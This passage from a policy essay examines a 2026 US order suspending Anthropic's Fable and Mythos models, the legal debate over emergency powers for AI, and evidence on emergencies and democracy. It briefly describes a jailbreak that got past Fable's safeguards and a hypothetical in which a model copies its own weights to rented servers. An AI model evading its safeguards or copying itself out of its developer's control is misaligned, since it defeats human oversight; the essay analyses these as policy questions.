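- Any use of the running model. This is the broadest theory and the weakest, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers.

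The department itself had taken this narrower view. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law, as long as no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

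The department's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. If distillation can copy much of a model's ability, giving access to the model starts to look like transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

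Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible. After the letter became public, other lawyers were more doubtful, and they seem to have the better argument on access to a hosted model.

No court ruled on whether the order was legal. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It had built its legal software on Fable and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that Lutnick had exceeded every statute he might rely on. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit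 After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, so neither the department nor the next company to receive such a letter will have a ruling to rely on.

### A grave flaw or a minor one

David Sacks gave the officials' account the day after the order. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that Amodei declined when officials asked him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

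Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes something much smaller. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and that other public models could do the same work without a jailbreak.

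Anthropic later tested this claim. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

Anthropic was testing its own product, so its results need outside support, and they have some. The security expert Katie Moussouris read Amazon's findings, though at Anthropic's request, and concluded that the prompts supported ordinary defensive work. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. The government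 has not published a finding that contradicts Anthropic's tests.

Officials had a better case for the shutdown on the night of June 11 than a week later. They had just heard that someone could get past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and they could not be sure that the next person would stop at minor flaws. But the value of a shutdown also depends on what other tools attackers could use.

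Suppose switching off Fable cost $1 billion, and an attack made with its help would do $100 billion of damage. If attackers had no substitute, a shutdown would be justified under the earlier formula once the chance of an attack passed about 1%. But if attackers without Fable would succeed 95% of the time using GPT-5.5 or Kimi, the shutdown would prevent, on average, only $5 billion of the damage from an attack, and the chance of an attack would have to be above about 17%. Whether the jailbreak worked therefore mattered less than whether other models could do the same things, and nobody has shown that officials checked the other models before acting.

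### The dispute with the Pentagon

Many people suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

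On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

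Congress created the supply chain power in response to fears that an adversary might sabotage military computer systems. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do this, since it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which an under secretary wrote after two of the three measures had been taken. Two days later, the under secretary emailed Amodei about their contract talks, saying "we are very close here".

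Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company due process. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that the government was expected to fight the ruling and that a narrower case was still pending in a Washington appeals court.

The ruling does not cover the June order, which came from a different department. But Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. The Decoder reports that a source told Axios the escalation may have had more to do with officials' annoyance at Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" than with the security risk.

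There is also evidence against retaliation. Several companies raised the alarm, officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they wrote a letter, and Lutnick began easing the order after two weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Officials may well have been both worried and annoyed. If the government had published its reasons, it would be easier to tell which mattered more.

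### The Defense Production Act

The law that Hegseth threatened to use dates from 1950, early in the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them first. Lin pointed out that using the law would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, days before the government called the company a national security threat.

President Joe Biden had used the same act in October 2023 for a different purpose. His executive order required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and their safety test results. He relied on a part of the act that lets the government survey industry, so companies had to report but did not need permission to release anything.

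Republican politicians and business groups objected that Congress had passed the act to secure military supplies, and that Biden was using it to regulate a new industry without a new law. Some also worried that the government would leak trade secrets. Defenders answered that officials cannot judge a danger they know nothing about, and that a reporting duty does little harm if the danger turns out to be small. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

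Biden's critics had a fair legal point, but his use of the act was much milder than Hegseth's threat. Biden used it to learn about the dangers of every very large model, while Hegseth, a cabinet secretary under the next president, threatened to use it to remove one company's safeguards. This is a problem for P5, because Congress cannot choose who will use a broad power or for what purpose.

Neither use would have helped in June. As Christakis notes, the act is much better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop.

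### Scoring the order

| Test | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A day from Jassy's call to the shutdown | Good |
| Accuracy | Other models could apparently do the same things | Probably poor |
| Reasons | No evidence published | Poor |
| Proportion | Two models offline worldwide over a flaw in one | Poor |
| Review | No hearing and no court ruling | Poor |
| Ending | Over in 18 days, but with no end date set | Mixed |

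The order's speed depended on the model and the company. Anthropic ran Fable as an online service and obeyed within five hours. A letter would have done little about a model whose weights were already public. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, pointed out that the Chinese company Moonshot released a version of Kimi K2.7 that anyone could use that same week, and that another Chinese lab soon released open weights too.

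Officials gave at least three reasons for the order. Sacks cited the jailbreak. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. These reasons can all be true, but they call for different remedies, because Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but could do nothing about weak government computers.

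The jailbreak got past safeguards that Mythos did not have, so it doesn't easily explain why the order included Mythos. Officials were also reportedly worried that China might gain access to Mythos. But the order took Mythos away from trusted organisations that were using it to find flaws in their own systems. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser, who works at a think tank on technology and national security, says he would have responded to a narrow jailbreak with a patch and monitoring. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix the flaw, officials had already tried something similar. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

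Members of Congress tried to review the decision while the models were still offline. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans, including Lieu and Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked to see the evidence, and asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard and who would decide when access could resume. They wanted answers by June 26, four days before the order ended.

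Kessler told the House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said such work belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre has roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser. Anthropic says the centre tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

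The order ended quickly mainly because both sides wanted it to. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a long ban on a leading American model could have damaged confidence in the whole industry. Lutnick lifted the ban after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The company also promised to give officials earlier access to new models. The order applied "until further notice," so it could have lasted a year if the company had been less valuable or the secretary more stubborn.

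### What the order means for P4 and P5

In June the department acted as fast as P4 requires. Its judgement was probably poor, though one mistake is little evidence of how often it would be wrong. In the earlier example, about 85% of warnings were false even with a good test, so even a careful government should expect an early false alarm. The process is stronger evidence against P4, because Lutnick could have sent the same letter whether or not anyone had checked the claim. Rasser complains that a rival's private report set off the shutdown and that nobody independent had to validate it.

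The FRONTIER Act would have fixed only part of this. A few minor software flaws would not meet its definition of a catastrophic risk, but a provisional order under the Act could last well over 18 days, so the shutdown might still have ended without a judge looking at the evidence.

The best argument for the order is that it was reversible. Anthropic restored both models, and most customers had other models to use in the meantime. If a false alarm costs $1 billion, then by the earlier calculation acting on a real one has to prevent only about $5.5 billion in damage for the policy to be worthwhile. People who accept P3 can reasonably say that 18 days without Fable is a small loss compared with a catastrophe that nobody can undo. But their argument also requires officials to act when the danger is real, and the June order is no evidence that they would. Nobody can show that it prevented an attack,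 and nobody knows what would have happened if Fable had stayed online.

The calculation also leaves out abuse, the *A* in P5. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show new models to the government before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Asked in July what would happen if the next company did not volunteer, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the risk of another shutdown could hang over Anthropic's share sale. At the government's request, and without needing a letter, OpenAI released its new models on June 26 first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were.

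## The politics of exception: who decides, and under what law

In June 2026 a cabinet secretary judged two AI models too dangerous for foreigners to use, issued an order under an export law, and never had to defend it before a judge. Legal theorists have argued for a century about whether law can constrain officials in an emergency. The answer matters most for P5. If it can't, the deadlines and hearings in bills like the FRONTIER Act will do little to limit the cost of abuse (*A* in the inequality).

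### Schmitt and Agamben

Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By the exception he meant a danger so extreme that a state must suspend its own laws to survive, which later writers call a state of exception.

1. Legal rules assume a normal situation.
2. Nobody can write a rule that foresees every extreme danger and says what ending it will take.
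3. When such a danger arrives, somebody has to decide that it has arrived and what to do about it, and no rule can make that decision for them.
4. Whoever can make that decision, and have others obey it, holds the highest power in the state.

AI fits step 2 well, because developers cannot fully predict what their own models will do. Schmitt also argued more broadly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, that even an everyday law needs somebody to apply it to particular cases, and that its text does not settle who that is. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, the homeland security secretary would decide which incidents fit its loose definition of loss of control.

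The argument is weakest in moving from the claim that somebody must decide to the claim that this person stands above the law. Legislators who cannot foresee a danger can still choose who will judge it, how long an emergency order lasts and who may overturn it. Schmitt conceded that a constitution could name the person who acts, but a law that can appoint someone can also limit and remove him. The commerce secretary could try to ignore the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit, as a follower of Schmitt would point out, but this would work only if the developer, the cloud companies and her own staff kept obeying her after the order had lapsed. Whether they would depends on the country and the circumstances, not on the nature of law.

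Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933. The next year, after Hitler had political rivals killed without trial, Schmitt published an essay arguing that Hitler had protected the law. His theory gave him no reason to object, because it identifies who made a decision and offers no way to tell whether the decision was right.

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben feared the power to suspend the law that Schmitt had welcomed. *State of Exception* (2003) argues that since the First World War governments have made the exception a normal way of governing. They suspend a law to deal with a crisis, the suspension becomes a precedent, and executives get used to issuing decrees with the force of law even when parliament is sitting. His examples include the decree that followed the Reichstag fire in 1933, which the Nazis never repealed, and President George W. Bush's order of November 2001 on detaining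 foreign terrorism suspects.

Agamben's worry that emergencies become permanent fits AI because the danger has no obvious end, so an emergency declared over it would have none either. But his theory is hard to test, since nearly any executive decree seems to confirm it. In February 2020 he dismissed Italy's first Covid-19 measures as irrational responses to a supposed epidemic. More than 70,000 Italians had died of the disease by the end of the year. Italy's state of emergency ended in March 2022, after 26 months.

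### The case for deferring to the executive

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the best case for executive speed in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about terrorism. They argue that a reasonably competent government has already taken every step that would improve both security and liberty, so any further gain in security requires giving up some liberty. A new threat makes security more valuable, which shifts the right balance. The executive is best placed to find the new balance because it has the secret information and can act in hours, while judges know only what the parties tell them and often rule months later. Posner and Vermeule conclude that judges and legislators should defer to the executive more in an emergency than they normally would.

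Posner and Vermeule claim that judges would do no better than officials in an emergency, and that officials are no more foolish or malicious then than at other times, not that officials are usually right. Critics often answer with a list of terrible emergency measures, which refutes them only if judges would have stopped those measures without also stopping good ones. Fear affects judges too. Louis Post, who freed many of the people arrested in the Palmer raids, gives their case some support because he worked for the executive branch. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents much more than statutes do, and that a president who wants the public's trust can bring in critics or outsiders to vouch for him.

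The argument applies to AI at least as well as to terrorism, since the evidence that a model is dangerous may be secret, highly technical and a few hours old. But the June order probably gave users little protection, which casts doubt on the idea that giving up liberty makes people safer.

Whether a judge should defer depends on how often the executive is right and how much the judge can find out. Suppose 70% of emergency orders are justified, and a judge who reviews an order on its first night is right 60% of the time. Out of 100 orders, she would reject 18 of the 30 bad ones and 28 of the 70 good ones. Most of her rejections would be mistakes, so she should let the orders stand. A month later, with evidence from both sides, she might be right 90% of the time. She would then reject 27 of the bad orders and only 7 of the good ones, so she should not defer.

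This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If P3 holds, lifting a justified order could be far worse than leaving a bad one in place, and the judge should wait for stronger evidence before lifting an order. The result also depends on the assumption that 70% of orders are justified. If only 40 of every 100 were, even the first-night judge would reject 36 bad orders and 16 good ones. After Judge Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic, a court would have some reason to start from a lower figure in that company's next case. Posner and Vermeule's argument therefore supports deferring for days or weeks to a government with a reasonable record, but not the June arrangement, in which the law made it very hard for a court to review the order at all.

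### Binding officials, or letting them break the law openly

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus thinks that law can bind officials even in an emergency. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006) he argues that a statute granting a power is not enough to make its use lawful. Officials also have to give reasons, and the people they affect must be able to contest those reasons before someone independent. A legislature can build institutions that do this quickly and with secret evidence. (Lazar's view that ordinary values keep their force in an emergency is close to his.)

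One such institution is Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which Parliament created in 1997. Its judges see secret intelligence, and security-cleared lawyers argue against the government on behalf of people facing deportation, though the lawyers generally cannot discuss the secret material with them. In 2002 the commission held that the government was discriminating by detaining only foreign terrorism suspects, and Britain's highest court agreed in 2004. A similar court for AI could hear a developer's challenge without publishing instructions for a cyberattack.

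Dyzenhaus also warns about "grey holes", where the law provides some checks but they are too weak to stop officials doing as they please. He considers these worse than having no law at all, because they make arbitrary power look legal. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order is close to a grey hole, because the department that issued the order also holds the developer's hearing, and court review mostly has to wait.

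Vermeule replied in a 2009 article, *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, that American law is full of such holes and always will be. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts some military decisions, and phrases such as "good cause" and "arbitrary" let judges demand less of agencies when they are worried. Judges do relax their standards in a crisis, but a vague standard can still restrain an agency. The court that struck down the interim rule for Navistar was applying one of those phrases.

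Oren Gross, another law professor, worries that changes made to the law to fit an emergency will outlast it. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he proposed that officials who think they must act illegally should do so, admit it publicly, and let voters, juries and legislators decide whether to excuse or punish them. He left the outcome uncertain on purpose, so that officials who risked prison would break the law only when the danger seemed great.

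When the Civil War began in 1861, Congress was not in session, and Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and navy without its approval. On July 4 he told Congress that he had taken these measures "whether strictly legal or not", and in August Congress approved them.

Most officials don't behave like Lincoln, because their lawyers can usually find a statute that might apply. In June, for example, Lutnick cited export rules and did not say he was breaking the law for the public good. Presidents have also become less likely to be punished, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that former presidents are at least presumptively immune from prosecution for official acts. Gross's proposal works best for a president who would have been fairly honest anyway.

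### How AI becomes a security issue

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argued in *Security* (1998) that an issue becomes a matter of security through speech, a process they called securitization. A person with some authority says that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience values, and that the usual rules must give way. If the audience accepts this, measures that would normally be unacceptable become legitimate. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year and nobody proposes detaining bad drivers without trial, whereas the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000, led to indefinite detention.

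Sanders's speech on December 2 fits the first half of the theory. He described a threat to human survival but asked only for an ordinary statute. Similarly, in September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026), and the EU then spent nearly another year finishing the AI Act in the usual way. With the June order, officials instead took an extraordinary measure first and explained it afterwards, because Lutnick already had a power that he could use without persuading anyone. Securitization theory is more useful for explaining how such powers become law than for predicting when an official will use them.

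Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 25 American texts and distinguished talk of threats from talk of risks. People who talk of threats name an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional action, while those who talk of risks describe harms that governments can manage with precautions and routine rules. A 2019 report by a national security commission mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labeled 10.67% of the passages they coded in it "militarization" and 3.34% "regulation." In Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. They prefer the language of risk because they expect it to lead to policies that last longer and make cooperation easier.

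That may be good advice, but wording is an unreliable guide to the powers behind it. Biden's order used the language of risk but relied on a wartime law, the Defense Production Act. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words appear near "safety" in official texts and found a related problem. The closest word was "health" in the EU, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China. The American texts included Biden's revoked order. Still, an agreement between governments to shut down "unsafe" models might mean little until they agreed on examples.

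### When the threat is extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument from speed about as far as it goes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn mostly beneficial or mixed ones, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make in a kitchen, for example, a few murderous people could have destroyed cities at will. Bostrom argued that a world with such a technology could survive only with much stronger powers of prevention. He described one version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He did not recommend building this now, and he acknowledged that even a system kept on standby would be dangerous because somebody might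 turn it on.

Bostrom's conclusion differs from the usual case for emergency powers because the danger he describes is permanent. An official who could act within an hour of an alarm would be too late if one person in a kitchen could destroy a city. Permanent surveillance would also make *A* enormous. A government that could see everything would be very hard to remove, and some people who worry about extinction consider permanent dictatorship a comparable disaster.

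In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small and unrepresentative group, many of them committed to a particular high-technology future, had shaped the study of existential risk, and that this affected which risks they studied and which remedies they considered. Cremer and Kemp wanted the public to help decide which risks to run. The public might then reject a dangerous technology instead of accepting a surveillance state to make it safe, though a frightened majority could also vote for surveillance. Their argument is a strong objection to letting a few experts decide how much danger is acceptable, but it is less useful for estimating the danger.

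The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why governments so often fail to act against threats to everyone. He studied cases from the 1946 negotiations over international control of atomic energy to climate change and AI. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report, he found that when leaders described a danger as a threat to their own nation, rivalry led the great powers to put their own strength first. His definition of failure included not dealing with the threat, which makes the finding partly circular. National measures can also help everyone. If Washington made AI companies guard their weights against Chinese spies, terrorists would find them harder to steal too. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raised the opposite worry about Sears's work, that security for all humanity might end up globalising power.

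None of this shows that the dangers are imaginary. Securitization theory by design leaves open whether a threat is real, so showing that someone has securitized AI is no evidence against P1 or P3. Sears himself, in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, treated humanity's capacity to destroy itself as a change in the material world. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, likewise calls nuclear war an "objective existential threat". But the terrorism of 2001 was real and Britain's detentions were still unlawful, so proving that AI is dangerous does not settle P5.

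People who doubt the danger need evidence about AI itself. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They want regulators to pay more attention to how companies and institutions already use AI. But they searched in September 2024 and excluded work that had not been peer-reviewed, including most of the results that AI companies and testers publish. Their review is a fair criticism of the academic literature up to then, but it is little help in judging the incidents of 2026.

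### The guardrail and the Super Intelligence Force

Schmitt's sovereign is a person, and Trump has described control over AI in similarly personal terms. In his post of September 14, 2026, he said that AI's only necessary guardrail was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He named Amodei as an example and ended by warning "Traitors, and Leakers", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*.

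Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, reads the post as a sign that Trump sees himself as the one man entitled to deal with AI on everyone's behalf. Cash, a former CIA lawyer, bases part of this reading on Trump's phrase "superior intelligence", which puts the machine above the public. The phrase is weak evidence, and the executive order of September 29 uses "Super Intelligence", which is closer to the ordinary technical term. The plain words of the post are better evidence. Posner and Vermeule could not accept the post's claim either, because they trust the executive for its departments, its information and its exposure to public opinion, and a clever president has the first two only if he listens to his staff.

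On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The group coordinates the government's work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to write a report on risks and opportunities, which would be due around the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Under its charter, the group is to review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents and recommend better responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

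*Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Trump had said he would model the Super Intelligence Force on the Space Force. But Congress created the Space Force by statute in 2019, and the Senate confirms its chief. No statute created the Super Intelligence Force, and the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as intelligence director but had no vote on his appointment to lead the new force. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic before the company was shut out of military work. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who received Amazon's warning about Fable in June.

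The group could still do some good. By naming one coordinator, the president has at least begun to settle who will act in an AI crisis. Clayton has run a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, though he has no background in the technology industry. But everyone in the group answers to the president, and its report goes to him. If the president made a mistake, nobody in this arrangement would have the job of telling Congress.

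### A model escapes tonight

Suppose that at 11 p.m. a developer's head of security calls the White House to say that an unreleased model has copied its weights to rented computers, some in Virginia and some abroad. No statute sets out a response. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) uses scenarios to examine whether the American government could detect and respond to emergencies that leave little time. In this case, the government knows about the emergency only because the developer reported it.

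The developer can cut its own network connections, and cloud companies can usually suspend a customer who breaks their terms, so the president's most useful step may be to ask them to do so. Anthropic refused such a request in June, but a cloud company would have much less reason to keep a runaway model running.

If a company did refuse, existing law would still apply, even without an AI statute. Federal judges can issue warrants by telephone at night. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete hackers' malicious code from hundreds of private email servers without first telling the owners. Prosecutors could ask for a similar warrant, but a warrant normally requires a crime, and if no person told the model to copy itself, a judge might reasonably ask who had committed one.

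The president could also claim power directly from the Constitution. President Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He reported the seizure to Congress the next day, and Congress did nothing. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days after the seizure. Several justices stressed that Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and decided not to. A president facing an escaped model would be in a weaker position because Congress has already considered the question. The AI Kill Switch Act has been before the House since July, and the president's opponents would cite it in court.

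Under most of these theories, the president should act on the first night. Cutting off a few thousand machines might cost $10 million. If a catastrophe could cost $1 trillion, the earlier formula justifies cutting them off when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.001%. Schmitt would only observe that the president had made the decision. Posner and Vermeule would tell the courts not to interfere for now. Dyzenhaus would want the president to consult a judge by phone or have a hearing that week. Gross would want him to tell the country the next morning if he thought he had broken the law.

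The disagreement matters more on the second night. Suppose the machines in Virginia are off, and the president now orders every AI developer in the country to shut down its models, saying that others may have escaped too. If that costs $50 billion, the chance of catastrophe has to be about 5% to justify the order, and the evidence is no longer one company's report about its own model. A president might give this order in good faith or to make the developers owe him a favour. A judge with security clearance could probably tell which within a few days, but in June it was unclear whether anyone had the right to bring her the case.

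No American order, lawful or not, can switch off copies of an AI system abroad. The president would have to ask other governments to do it, perhaps including China's. Cybernews reports that on September 29 Trump said he did not want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI.

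## The record of emergency measures

Posner and Vermeule expect officials to do about as well in an emergency as at other times, while Agamben expects emergency rule to become permanent. Researchers now have data on hundreds of emergencies, which give a rough idea of *E* and *A* in the inequality for P5, the harm from an authority's mistakes and from its abuse of power.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

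Lührmann and Rooney provide the most direct evidence on abuse. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), they studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency, meaning that it lost democratic qualities such as fair elections, a free press or independent courts. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), they raised the estimate to 75%.

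These figures are relative. If 2 in 100 democracies eroded in a typical year without an emergency, about 3 in 100 would erode in a year with one.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because governments choose when to declare emergencies. A leader who already wants to escape the limits on his power has an extra reason to declare one. Suppose researchers have 10,000 yearly records of democracies, 2,000 of them from years under such a leader. These leaders have an emergency in force half the time, and other leaders 30% of the time. Suppose also that democracy erodes in 30% of years under such leaders and 3% of years under others, whether or not an emergency is in force. Emergencies would then have no effect on erosion, but erosion would still occur in 372 of the 3,400 emergency years (10.9%) and only 468 of the 6,600 other years (7.1%). Emergencies would appear to make erosion 54% more likely.

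Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth or its recent wars, but nobody can measure what a leader intends. Crises can also damage democracy on their own. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments were more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis, when democracy may be in trouble anyway. Lührmann and Rooney allow for this by comparing states of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

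In Turkey, emergency rule was probably both a symptom and a cause of democratic decline. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency that lasted two years. He dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, and in 2017, while the emergency was still in force, he narrowly won a referendum that greatly increased the president's powers. Turkish democracy had been weakening for years before the coup, but Erdoğan could hardly have dismissed so many people so quickly under ordinary law. In Hungary, emergency rule looks more like a symptom. According to a study by the Israel Democracy Institute, rapid decline there began in 2010, a decade before parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree during the pandemic.

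Counts of formal declarations also miss many emergency measures taken without one. The same study describes how India's president, at the initiative of Narendra Modi's government, issued many orders that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would not appear in a database of emergencies either, because nobody declared an emergency.

If emergencies are mostly a symptom of democratic decline, withholding emergency powers would protect democracy less than the 59% suggests, since a determined leader would find another way to undermine it. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that terrorism harms democracy more by building up the state's repressive machinery and encouraging populism than through emergency powers. But if emergencies also speed up the decline, a new power is most dangerous under the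 leaders who are most eager to use it.

### Whether emergency powers save lives

P4 requires an authority that acts well, and natural disasters offer a way to test this because researchers can count the deaths. Nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, which differ in how easily a government can declare an emergency and what it can then do. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) compared these provisions with deaths in natural disasters and found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, even after controlling for disaster severity. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

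These findings don't show that emergency powers kill people. Countries with weak public services and a history of deadly disasters may have written stronger powers into their constitutions, in which case the deaths would partly explain the powers. Presidential democracies also saved more lives than parliamentary ones, which favours a strong executive. The safest reading is that extra power on paper doesn't make a government good at responding. A good response, including to an AI emergency, probably depends more on having trained people and equipment ready.

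Emergency measures can also break the law. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) collected 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13%, unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, possibly because each extra requirement is another rule that a hurried government can break.

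The pandemic reversed the pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and more likely where the rule of law was stronger. New Zealand's case suggests how this could happen. Its government declared an emergency on March 25, 2020, and ended it seven weeks later, after 21 Covid-19 deaths. In August the High Court ruled that the stay-at-home order had been necessary and proportionate, but had no proper legal basis for its first nine days. A researcher could fairly count that as an unlawful emergency, but it also saved lives, ended quickly and was reviewed by an independent court. The share of unlawful emergencies is therefore a poor measure of *A*.

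In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) tested the belief that nobody can restrain the executive in a crisis. They surveyed more than 100 countries during the first months of the pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments played important parts in controlling the response. In Israel, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that the security service could not keep tracking infected people's phones unless parliament passed a law allowing it. The survey covers only a few months, and the existence of a check does not show how much difference it made. But it is good evidence against Schmitt's claim that power in an emergency belongs to whoever can decide on the exception.

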